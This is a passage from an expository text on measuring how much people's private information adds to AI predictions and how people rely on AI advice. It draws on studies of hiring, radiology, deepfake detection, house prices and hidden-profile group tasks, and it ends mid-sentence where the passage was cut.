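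A positive result may reflect skill in reading the CV as well as private information. To separate the two, Guo, Ustun and Hullman compare the payoff from the model's inputs alone with the payoff from those inputs and the person's decisions together. This is close to testing for conditional independence, except that the result is in units of payoff.

The estimate is only as good as the forecasts. Guo and colleagues prove that good calibration limits one kind of error in the estimate, the kind that could be removed by choosing better actions based on the same forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the applicants given a 70 per cent chance of success do succeed. Calibration alone is not enough, because forecasts that gave every applicant the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but would make all information appear worthless.

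In practice, the estimated value can depend a good deal on the method. The researchers estimated the value of a set of chest X-rays in three ways and got 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The neural network gave the lowest value even though its forecasts scored best, which is odd because the payoff in this case was the forecast score.

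The ideal decision-maker also knows exactly how reliable each source is, but a firm with a few dozen records does not. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) find that a decision-maker without that knowledge can still guarantee an improvement when the AI's errors and the person's are negatively correlated, meaning the two tend to err in opposite directions.

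### Checking many payoff rules at once

Firms and hospitals often can't say exactly how much they lose from a mistake. Because the impression's value varied from 0 to 0.30 depending on the payoffs, this uncertainty could make any single estimate nearly useless. Guo and colleagues address the problem using the result that every payoff rule for yes-or-no outcomes can be built from simple rules, each with one threshold probability at which the best action changes. The threshold is one half for the rule with payoffs of +1 and −1, and five sixths for the rule with a loss of 5.

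An analyst can calculate the value of two sources at every threshold from 0 to 1. If one source is worth at least as much as the other at every threshold, it is worth at least as much under any payoff rule, and statisticians call it *Blackwell more informative*, after David Blackwell. If each source is worth more at some thresholds, the better one depends on the payoffs.

This works well for ranking sources, such as two managers or two models. It is less useful for judging whether a single source is worth having. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest taking the lowest value over all thresholds as a worst case, but for most real evidence that value will be close to zero, because hardly any evidence would change the decision at an extreme enough threshold.

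### Two models of equal accuracy

Guo and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts how much people gain from a model. They recruited 421 people in the United States to guess the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person guessed the prices of 12 houses from six features, then saw a model's prediction for each house and could revise the guess. The researchers disguised two features, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on an altered scale to make them hard to use.

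One model used all six features, with noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four features that people could understand. Both were off by about 14 per cent on average, but the first could add more to people's guesses. An ideal decision-maker who already had those guesses would cut the average error by an estimated 4.61 percentage points with the first model and 2.00 with the second.

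| Reduction in people's average error (percentage points) | Model with more to add | Model with less to add |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Prediction and a list of each feature's effect on it | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| The same list, with the complementary features highlighted | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All participants | 6.24 | 5.96 |

Overall, the model with more to add helped people more, as predicted, but by only 0.28 points, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple tests). In two of the three conditions, the model with less to add helped slightly more. The overall advantage came entirely from the third condition, which highlighted the features from which the model drew information that people's guesses lacked. The gap there was 1.63 points and highly significant. Part of that gap arose because people using the model with less to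 add improved less when they saw highlights.

So the evidence is fairly good that pointing out complementary information helps when there is plenty of it, but weak that people benefit from it unaided. One reason may be that people also had much to gain from the models in other ways. Their errors fell by about six points with either model, more than the ideal decision-maker's gain in both cases. The ideal decision-maker corrects any regular bias in the guesses, such as a habit of guessing low, before counting what the model adds. Real participants had not corrected their biases, and any reasonably accurate model would have helped them do so.

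The researchers also looked at older data from 1,088 people who answered four kinds of yes-or-no question with and without AI advice. The advice improved people's forecasts most on the art task, where it had the most to add. But it helped more on the cities task, where it had the least to add, than on the census task. With only four tasks, this is weak evidence that people improve more when the advice has more to add.

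In the house-price experiment, only the model had extra information. The experiment tested the value of a model to people, and the researchers say that studies in which people have private information are still to come.

### Radiologists' reports and faked videos

In a demonstration with hospital records, Guo and colleagues measured how much radiologists' reports add to the predictions of AI models. They used chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, the radiologists' written reports, and predictions from five image models. The outcome was whether the patient's heart was working properly, as judged by two blood tests. Unlike a majority vote of other radiologists, blood tests don't depend on how anyone reads an image.

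The reports added value to the predictions of all five models. Each model also captured value that the reports had missed, equal to at least a fifth of what an ideal decision-maker could get from the reports and all five models combined. The value the reports added could come from private information or from skill in reading the images, and these figures can't separate the two. VisionTransformer was the best model to pair with the reports at every threshold the researchers tried, so a hospital choosing among the five would not need to decide first how serious a missed diagnosis is.

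The other demonstration used judgements from 5,524 people who watched videos and said how likely each was to be a deepfake, first alone and then with a model's prediction. The researchers measured the value of each source of information as a share of the value available to an ideal decision-maker who had all the judgements and predictions, plus seven features of each video, such as blurriness. The model's predictions contained about 65 per cent of that value, people's first judgements about 15 per cent, and their final judgements, made after seeing the prediction, about 30 per cent. An ideal decision-maker would therefore have done better with only the model's predictions than with only people's final judgements.

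The measure can also show which evidence people and models fail to use. The model had used most of the information in a flickering face, but people had not. Knowing whether the person in the video had dark skin added more to the model's predictions than to people's judgements, which suggests that people were already using this information more. After people saw the model's predictions, most features would still have added about as much to their judgements as before, so they seem to have moved towards the model's answer without noticing what it was based on.

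The 15 per cent may slightly understate the information in the participants' judgements. The calculation treats "70 per cent" as meaning the same thing from everybody, but one person may say 70 where another would say 55. Somebody who knew how each participant tends to use percentages could learn more from the same judgements.

### Knowledge that never reached the judgement

Guo and colleagues' method depends on their explicit assumption that any information people use will eventually show up as variation in their decisions. Like ExpertTest, it therefore misses information people have but don't use.

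Suppose the model gives a group of applicants a 60 per cent chance of success and recommends hiring them all. With payoffs of +1 and −1, the manager's impressions would be worth 0.20 per applicant. If she always follows the model, her decisions are identical for the whole group, so combining them with the model's predictions adds nothing and the estimated value of her impressions is zero. If she acts on her impressions for a random half of the applicants and follows the model for the rest, the estimate is 0.10. The estimate changes with how often she acts on her knowledge, even though the knowledge itself is the same.

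Given the zero, the firm might gain more by asking her to rely less on the model than by stopping the interviews.

A manager can use her information perfectly and still leave no record of it. Suppose each applicant has a 90 per cent chance of being a good hire, and a good hire pays +1 and a bad one −1. She is right to hire everyone, including those who interview badly. If the cost of a bad hire later rises to 5, her impressions become worth 0.22 per applicant, but an analyst working from her old decisions would still put their value at zero. Checking every threshold wouldn't help, because she wrote down only "hire". In the X-ray demonstration, the researchers lost information in a similar way when they reduced each written report to positive, negative or uncertain.

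A percentage or rating preserves more information than a yes or no, and a judgement people make before they see the model's advice is less likely to copy it. If the firm wants to know what the interviews are worth, the manager should write down her impression of each applicant before she looks at the model's prediction, even when she is certain to hire.

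## Accuracy and deference as measures of use

If the manager records her initial judgement before she sees the model's advice, the firm will eventually have that judgement, the advice, her final judgement and the outcome for each applicant. Researchers have used such records to build many measures of how people use a model and what they add to it. Some of the most common measures give the same result for a manager who corrects the model's mistakes and one who overrides its correct predictions.

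### One agreement rate, three scores

Suppose four managers each decide whether to hire the same 100 applicants. A model advises them and is right about 70 of the applicants, and the firm somehow learns the right decision for all 100. Anna overrides the model 20 times, always when it is wrong. Boris also overrides it 20 times, but always when it is right. Clara never overrides it. David overrides ten of its errors and ten of its correct recommendations.

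| | Agreement rate | Accuracy | Followed the model when it was right | Overrode the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 90% | 70 of 70 | 20 of 30 |
| Boris | 80% | 50% | 50 of 70 | 0 of 30 |
| Clara | 100% | 70% | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 |
| David | 80% | 70% | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 |

Anna and Boris have the same agreement rate, though her accuracy is 40 points higher than his. Clara and David have the same accuracy, but Clara shows no sign of using any knowledge of her own, while David corrected a third of the model's errors and lost the gain by overriding ten correct recommendations. If his good overrides came from telephone calls and his bad ones from handshakes, the firm would want him to keep overriding the model based on the calls but not the handshakes.

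David's score is better than random overrides would usually produce. Someone who overrode 20 recommendations at random would, on average, override six wrong ones and 14 correct ones, and score 62. The chance of overriding ten or more wrong ones at random is about 3 in 100. So a person who often overrides the model but still matches its score probably has some ability to spot its mistakes.

With yes-or-no decisions, the last two columns follow from the first two. The number of errors a person overrode is (accuracy − agreement rate + model's error rate) / 2, which for David is (70 − 80 + 30) / 2 = 10. This formula doesn't work with three or more options, because a person can reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer.

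### Whether the advice changed anything

A high agreement rate may not reflect deference. A manager who is right 60 per cent of the time and never sees the advice will still agree with the model in 54 per cent of cases, if their errors are unrelated. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers need to know what people judged before they saw it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them asked for a judgement both before and after the advice.

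A fifth manager, Elena, is right about 60 of the 100 applicants before she sees the model's advice. She and the model agree about 60 applicants, and they are right about 45 of those and wrong about 15. They disagree about the other 40, where the model is right 25 times and Elena 15. After seeing the advice, she switches to the model's answer in 30 of the 40. Her final agreement rate is 90 per cent, but she already agreed with the model in two thirds of those cases before she saw its advice.

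The *switch fraction* counts only the changes, but researchers calculate it in different ways. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides the switches by the number of initial disagreements, which gives Elena 75 per cent. Raees and Papangelis describe it as a share of all decisions, which gives her 30 per cent. Both versions measure how much the advice influenced her decisions, but not whether it improved them.

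For numerical judgements, the weight on advice serves a similar purpose. The manager who moved from 50 to 58 after hearing 70 had a weight of 0.4. The applicant went on to score 55, so the best weight would have been 0.25. For an applicant about whom she knew nothing beyond the CV, it might have been 1. An average weight doesn't show whether she trusts the model less where she knows more. Suppose she has private information about half of the applicants. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.1 for those applicants and 0.7 for the others, her average is 0.4, the same as if she had used 0.4 throughout. The weight can also be extreme when the initial estimate is close to the advice. A manager who says 69, hears 70 and settles on 72 has a weight of 3.

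### Rightly following and rightly rejecting

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a pair of rates that use the initial judgement and the outcome together:

- *relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right, the share in which the person ends up right
- *relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong, the share in which the person stays right

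Elena switched to the model's answer in 20 of the 25 cases where it could correct her, so her rate of rightly following is 80 per cent. She kept her own answer in 5 of the 15 cases where she could correct the model, so her rate of rightly rejecting is 33 per cent.

These rates leave out every case in which the person and the model agreed from the start. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that a person who ends up with the model's correct answer may have recognised good advice or may already have had the same answer. Older measures count both as appropriate reliance. Researchers also use different terms for switching from a wrong answer to the model's right one. Some call it "correct AI reliance" and others "beneficial over-reliance".

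Each rate is easy to raise alone. Somebody who always switches to the AI's answer will have a rate of 100 per cent for rightly following it and zero for rightly rejecting it, and somebody who never switches will have the reverse. A person who switches in 75 per cent of disagreements, without any idea who is right, will have rates of about 75 and 25, and the two rates of anyone who switches blindly will add up to about 100. Elena's add up to 113, so she chose when to switch slightly better than chance.

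This sum helps in interpreting experiments. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants tended to have a high rate of rightly following advice and a low rate of rightly rejecting it. The paper interprets this as relying on the AI even when it was wrong. Participants did rely on it in those cases, but people who simply switch often would produce the same pattern. Participants who took longer over a decision were better at rejecting wrong advice and worse at following right advice, which looks more like a general reluctance to switch than a better ability to spot mistakes.

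Explanations of the model's advice seem to work in the opposite direction. *Explain To Decide* reports that in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, explanations affected how often people rightly followed the advice but had no significant effect on how often they rightly rejected it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad. When a model is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise their score for appropriate reliance.

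### Too much deference, or deference in the wrong cases

Nobody can follow all correct advice and reject all wrong advice without knowing the outcomes in advance. Clara made 30 mistakes, all by accepting wrong advice, and under the usual definition every one of them is over-reliance. But if she couldn't tell which 30 pieces of advice were wrong, she could do no better than follow the model every time.

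Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads researchers into contradictions. When people with a model do better than people alone but worse than the model alone, they seem to rely on it too little. But most of their individual mistakes come from accepting wrong recommendations, which looks like relying on it too much. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the model, and compare it with that of an ideal decision-maker who has to choose between the person's initial judgement and the model's advice in each case.

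Suppose the firm records which applicants Elena had telephoned a former employer about. The 40 disagreements then divide as follows:

| | Disagreements | Model right | Elena right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena made a call | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| No call | 20 | 17 | 3 |

The ideal decision-maker would side with Elena whenever she had made a call and with the model otherwise. Including the 45 cases that both had right from the start, this gives 45 + 12 + 17 = 74 correct decisions. Following the model throughout gives 70, so combining the two can add four points.

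Elena got none of them. She held on to her own judgement for eight applicants with a call and was right about five, and for two without a call and was wrong about both. Her final score is 70. Guo and colleagues' method divides the four lost points into two parts:

1. Elena followed the model in 30 of the 40 disagreements, whereas the ideal is 20. Even if she had chosen those 30 as well as possible, following it in all 20 cases without a call and in ten of the others, she could have expected only 72. The two points between 74 and 72 are her *reliance loss*, from following the model too often.
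2. She actually scored 70. The two points between 72 and 70 are her *discrimination loss*, from following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of the possible gain, so each is one half here. Telling Elena to trust her own judgement more might reduce the first loss, but to reduce the second she has to learn that her calls are worth more than her reading of the CV.

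Even the ideal decision-maker in this example scores below 100 per cent on both of Schemmer and colleagues' rates, so 100 per cent is the wrong target. The ideal decision-maker rightly follows in 17 of 25 cases (68 per cent, lower than Elena's 80) and rightly rejects in 12 of 15 (80 per cent). To use her calls well, Elena would have to reject some correct advice that she now follows.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments and reached different diagnoses. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with a model that was much better at it than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the people's opinions, so the experiment was poorly suited to testing for complementarity. In another, people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) with a model about as accurate as they were. Together they did better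 than either alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the model too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this caused very little of the loss. Almost all of it came from following the model on the wrong questions. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. With the model's advice, those who gave a probability did better than people alone, while those who answered yes or no did about as well as people alone.

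Overfitting can distort estimates of the discrimination loss, as it can estimates of the value of information. The main analysis in effect assumes that an ideal decision-maker can tell who will be right about each LSAT question, which exaggerates the loss. Guo and colleagues report the same conclusions after repeating the analysis with similar cases grouped together, so their diagnosis is probably right even if their main estimate of the loss is too high.

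### Beating the better of the two

Most people who put a professional in charge of a model hope for complementarity, which means that the pair does better than either the person or the model alone. As with the clinicians and the formula, the pair beats the model if the person's right overrides outnumber the wrong ones. It beats the person alone if the helpful switches outnumber the harmful ones. Elena made five right overrides and five wrong ones, so she tied with the model. She made 20 helpful switches and ten harmful ones, so she beat her unaided score by ten.

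Pairs like Elena and her model, which improve on the person but not on the model, are typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Differences were measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Compared with the better of the two alone, people with AI scored 0.27 lower when choosing among fixed options and 0.19 higher when creating something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could have been due to chance.

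The averages combine cases with opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. With photographs of birds, the model was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, the model was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 55 per cent of the time, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

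Part of the difference may be arithmetic. If a model is right about 95 of 100 applicants, a manager can correct only five errors but could wrongly override 95 correct recommendations. If she overrides six of those, she will be less accurate than the model even if she corrects all five errors. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes a further problem, a "dominance trap", in seven sets of clinical data. Clinicians corrected the model less where it was much stronger than they were, and so missed some of the gains that were still possible.

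The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and includes almost none of the earlier studies. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. But the second figure is based on only 171 results, because the other experiments did not report how the AI did alone. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage, so some individual entries may be wrong, but extraction errors would have to be large and consistent to turn a loss of 0.35 into a gain.

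### What the pooled experiments left out

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten papers included a condition in which people learned the outcomes. On average, human–AI pairs beat the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.12 in those conditions and fell short by 0.17 in the others, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger among results where the AI explained its advice, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it.

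The criticism of the studies' design is convincing, because a manager who never hears how her hires turned out can't learn whether her phone calls are more reliable than the model. The evidence that feedback would solve the problem is weaker, since the gain of 0.30 comes from only 24 results and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Berger and colleagues say that researchers still need to run such experiments.

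They also cite a more basic objection from Hullman, Kale and Hartline's *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024). Some experiments give participants too little information for even an ideal decision-maker to identify the correct response. A participant who does badly in such an experiment has not shown bias or a failure to use what she knows.

The choice of participants and tasks matters at least as much for the question of private information. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often recruited online, and nearly half of the experiments used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. In tasks like the bird and hotel-review tasks, the person and the model judge the same photograph or text. Such experiments involve little private information, so we can learn almost nothing from their average result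 about a manager who has telephoned a former employer.

### Shared errors and conversations

When a person and a model are both wrong, choosing between their answers can't help. Suppose a manager and a model are each right about 70 of 100 applicants. If they are wrong about the same 30, they never disagree, so the manager gains nothing by choosing between their answers. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about only nine, and a manager who always chose the right answer when they disagreed would be right about 91. If they are never both wrong, she could be right about all 100. Private information should reduce the overlap in their errors, because it can make the manager right about applicants whose CVs are misleading.

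Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Asking the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Because the errors are correlated, a cautious person who doesn't know how good the model is can be certain of gaining from it only if the model is accurate enough, and the person's own judgement poor enough, to outweigh the correlation.

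*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives a threshold of error correlation above which no rule for combining two judges' answers and confidence ratings can beat both judges. It puts the threshold at roughly the judges' accuracy, for example 0.8 if both are right 80 per cent of the time. But that approximation is derived for judges who do barely better than guessing. At 80 per cent accuracy, the paper's formula gives 3.2, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper is right that shared errors limit the gain from combining judgements, but its threshold is not safe to use.

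These limits apply to choosing between or blending finished answers. In a conversation, a person can also tell the model something or notice a flaw in its reasoning, and the two may reach an answer that neither had. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Both models are now well behind the best. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 39 per cent. With either model, the pairs did better than the stronger partner alone. People improved even on questions the model could not solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

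Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment that included the LSAT questions, in which 1,621 people received fixed advice and could not reply to it. On every question the model got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. Overall, people with advice achieved between 21 and 38 per cent of the gain available to someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the advice. People varied almost as much in deference as in judgement, so a very deferential person could look skilled with a good model and unskilled with a poor one. The pairs' advantage on the LSAT questions over the better of person and model alone may not extend to other questions of the same kind. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, the result no longer held, though it still held for the experiment's two other tasks.

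### Losing to the model while knowing something

Elena's telephone calls were informative. When she had made one and disagreed with the model, she was right in 12 of 20 cases. Her final accuracy only matched the model's, because she deferred to it in seven of those 12 cases and wrongly overrode it in five other cases. One more wrong override would have made her less accurate than the model, even with the same knowledge.

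As with the clinicians' overrides, a disappointing total doesn't show that the manager had nothing to add. The accuracy of a person and a model together depends on what the person knows, how well she weighs it, how often she defers to the model, and how good the model is. If the firm installs a better model, a manager who beat the old one may lose to the new one even though she knows as much as before.

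We also can't safely infer that people have private information when they and a model do better together than either does alone. The people who did so on the LSAT questions had none, because everything they needed was on the page. They must have read some of the questions better than the model did.

Ferrario and colleagues add that a pair can beat both of its members and still be bad at the task, if both are worse alone. They also point out that a yes-or-no test doesn't measure how large the gain is or how much work it took. One extra correct decision in 100 counts the same as 20, even if the one took an hour of interviewing per applicant. No one can apply the test until the outcomes are known, so Elena can't use it to decide whom to believe about the applicant in front of her.

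A better way to find out whether people use a particular piece of information is to compare people who have it with people who don't. Suppose the firm gives notes of the reference calls to a randomly chosen half of its managers and shows all of them the model's advice. Managers with the notes get 69 of 100 decisions right, those without get 66, and the model gets 70. Although neither group beats the model, the *accuracy gain* of three points shows that the notes contain information about the outcome and that the managers used at least part of it, provided the groups are large enough to rule out luck. The managers' other weaknesses, such as misreading CVs, affect both groups about equally and largely cancel out. The random choice matters because managers who choose to call references may be better judges anyway.

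Even this measure gives only a net result, since the notes may have led to eight good changes and five bad ones. If the gain were zero, the notes might be worthless, or the managers might have ignored them because the model's advice seemed good enough. The firm could distinguish these cases by also giving the notes to managers who work without the model. If the notes help those managers but not the ones who get the model's advice, the second group is probably failing to use helpful information, unless the model's advice already reflects the information in the notes.

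## Isolating private information in an experiment

Most laboratory studies of private information follow much the same plan as the firm that gave reference notes to a random half of its managers, but they differ in details that affect what a result can mean.

### Choices in the design

To create private information, a researcher can train the model without one column of a data set, or leave the model unchanged and give people something extra, such as a conversation with the applicant. If a column is withheld, the researcher knows exactly what the model is missing and can work out how much that column would help. But the gap is artificial, so the experiment can show how people use private information but not how often they have it. A real conversation is closer to working life, but nobody knows beforehand whether it will reveal anything useful. With either method, it is best to give everyone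 the same advice from the model and vary only what people know. If the model had the column for one group and not the other, the advice would differ too, and people might do better just because they followed better advice.

The outcomes can be real, or the researcher can generate them from a formula. A formula avoids several of the difficulties with court and company records. Every applicant has an outcome, even those the participant rejects, and no decision can change it. The researcher can also calculate what an ideal decision-maker would score. But the researcher also decides how much the private information helps predict outcomes, so if people who have it beat the model, the result may only reflect the large weight the formula gave it. With real outcomes, the researcher can learn how much the information helps, but participants may also know things that nobody meant to give them, such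 as what houses cost in their own town.

Researchers also have to decide whether to tell participants what the model lacks. A participant who isn't told and ignores her private information may not have realised that the model lacked it. Telling her removes this explanation, but it also gives her a strong hint about what to pay attention to, which few managers get at work.

Recording a manager's judgement before she sees the advice shows what the advice changed. However, a manager who has just committed to an answer may be less willing to follow the advice than one who sees it from the start. Researchers can avoid this by comparing separate groups with and without advice, but they then need more participants.

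### A photograph the model never saw

In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict the asking prices of real houses in southern California from the street, the city, the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. People recruited online estimated the prices of 15 houses. All of them saw the model's five inputs, and a random half also saw a photo of each house. The instructions stressed that the model had never had the photos. For each house, participants gave their own estimate, saw the model's prediction with a range of uncertainty, and then adjusted the prediction as they thought best.

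| Average error | Without the photo | With the photo | Reduction with the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate | $251,282 | $200,510 | $50,772 |
| After seeing the model's prediction | $160,095 | $148,009 | $12,086 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 | – |

People who saw the photo improved on the model by $15,071, compared with only $2,985 for those who didn't, a gain that could easily have been luck. Because who saw the photos was random and everyone had the same model, this is good evidence that people found useful information in the photos and could add it to the model's prediction.

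The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Everyone judged the same 15 houses, and photos might matter more or less for other houses. The researchers also recruited 60 people for each group, then dropped 7 from the group without the photo and 12 from the group with it, partly because their estimates were outliers. Excluding outliers can make a group look more accurate, and the researchers dropped more people from the group that did better.

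The photo was worth only about a quarter as much once people had the model's prediction. It is tempting to conclude that the prediction made them neglect the photo, but even an ideal decision-maker would get less from a photo after receiving good advice. Suppose the written facts lead to an estimate with an expected squared error of 1, and the photo to a separate estimate, also with an error of 1. If the two errors are unrelated, the best mix of the estimates has an error of

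1 / (1/1 + 1/1) = 0.50

so the photo is worth 0.50. Now suppose a model makes better use of the written facts and gets the error down to one third. Adding the photo then gives

1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25

and the photo is worth only 0.08, the difference between a third and a quarter. Its worth has fallen by more than 80 per cent, and nobody has neglected anything.

In a fuller account of the experiment, published in 2025, Hemmer and colleagues compare participants with a hypothetical person who always picks whichever estimate is closer to the correct answer, the participant's or the model's. That person would have reduced the model's error by $42,995 without the photo and $61,970 with it. Participants achieved 34 per cent of that gain without the photo and 45 per cent with it, but lost much of it by making other predictions worse. Nobody could have reached 100 per cent without knowing the answers.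 People with the photo had more to contribute and contributed a larger share of it, so there is no sign here that they neglected the photo.

In a companion experiment, Hemmer and colleagues gave people and models the same information and varied the models' abilities instead. Participants named the object in each of 15 distorted pictures, with help from one of two models. Both models misidentified 27 per cent of the pictures, but the researchers had trained one of them to do well on pictures that people find hard. People alone were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Their error rate fell to 25 per cent with the ordinary model and to 15 per cent with the specially trained one. As with the LSAT questions, people and models did better together than either did alone, even though neither had private information. The comparison between people with and without the photo in the house-price study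 is therefore better evidence about private information than the fact that they beat the model.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists were studying private information in groups long before researchers included AI in the experiments. In a *hidden profile* task, each member of a group receives some facts that everybody has and some that nobody else has. The researchers distribute the facts so that the best option looks poor to each member, and the members can see its merits only when they pool what they know.

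In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad. In some groups, every student read all the points, while in others, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. In one version of the
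 second condition, each student also read all of B's good points and only one of his bad ones.

When everyone had all the facts, 83 per cent of the groups chose A. When the facts were divided, only seven of the 38 groups (18 per cent) did, although the four students in each group had every fact between them and the researchers had warned them that others might know things they didn't. Each of those seven groups included at least two students who had favoured A from the start. In the version that favoured B, discussion raised individual support for B from 61 to 75 per cent.

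Part of the explanation is that a fact known to more people has more chances of coming up. If each student has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she has read, a fact that all four have read has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact that only one has read has a 30 per cent chance. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to remember and put forward facts that support the candidate they already prefer. After the discussion, students in the groups with divided facts remembered more of the winner's good points, but not significantly more of his bad points. They had read most of the good points beforehand, and their colleagues could have told them about the bad ones. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, add that there may also be too many facts for people to remember.

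Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, similarly asked three-person groups to choose which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts all three members had been given, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many of the unshared facts they discussed.

A participant in the house-price study who sees a photo only has to let it affect her own estimate, but in a hidden profile somebody has to say what she knows, the others have to believe it, and all of them have to be willing to change their minds. The hidden profile is therefore closer to the manager's position when she works with a chatbot.

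*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) added a chatbot to a hidden profile task. Teams of students had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers divided these facts into three overlapping packets. In every packet, the best pilot had three good points and three bad, while each of the others had four good and two bad, so anyone who relied on a single packet would choose wrongly.

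| Who had the facts | Teams | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, one packet each | 25 | 28% |
| Three people, one packet each, and a chatbot with all the facts | 28 | 68% |
| Two people, one packet each, and a chatbot with the third packet | 28 | 29% |

The chatbot, called Alex, ran on GPT-3.5, an early model by current standards. Teams knew that Alex had relevant information, but not how much. Alex had every fact the people had and recommended the right pilot, so a team could do well just by accepting its recommendation. The 68 per cent figure therefore shows little about how people use private information.

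The teams in the last row had a harder task. Alex had facts they needed but recommended the wrong pilot, because it had been given only one packet. The sensible response was to reject its recommendation and use its facts. Most teams rejected the recommendation, and they discussed Alex's facts at length. They also mentioned 58 per cent of the unshared facts, compared with 39 per cent in the teams without a chatbot. Yet they were no more accurate, so getting private facts into the conversation was evidently not enough. Most of them chose a pilot whom one of the two people had preferred before the discussion, and all eight teams that chose correctly included somebody who already favoured the best pilot.

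Zercher and colleagues suspect that people distrusted facts that no other person could confirm. These teams trusted Alex less than the teams whose chatbot had all the facts (3.21 compared with 3.47 on a five-point scale). But the researchers measured trust after the discussion, when Alex had already recommended a poor candidate, so the distrust may have been a reaction to bad advice. Each arrangement also had fewer than 30 teams, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the first row and the last.

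### Hiring with a rating the AI lacks

In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, there is much less doubt about what participants knew. Each of the 752 participants worked alone, online, as a hiring manager. They saw ratings from 1 to 5 for each candidate's education and experience and, in the second half of the experiment, for personality fit. This last rating was the private information, and it represented what a manager might learn from meeting the candidate. The right answer came from a logistic formula, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

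log-odds of hiring = constant + 1 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

The AI never received the rating for personality fit, which was the most important of the three. One more point for personality fit multiplies the odds that hiring is the right answer by about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education.

The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to work out the pattern from ten past decisions that listed only education, experience and the result. In two of them, the candidates had identical ratings, 3 for education and 2 for experience, but one was hired and the other was not. The AI had no way to explain the difference. Participants learned from the same ten cases.

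Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the fit rating and less accurate than people with it. They wanted to find out whether people use knowledge like this rating less when they can read the AI's reasoning. Because they chose the weights, the experiment can't be used to estimate how much managers typically know that an AI doesn't.

The experiment had four stages:

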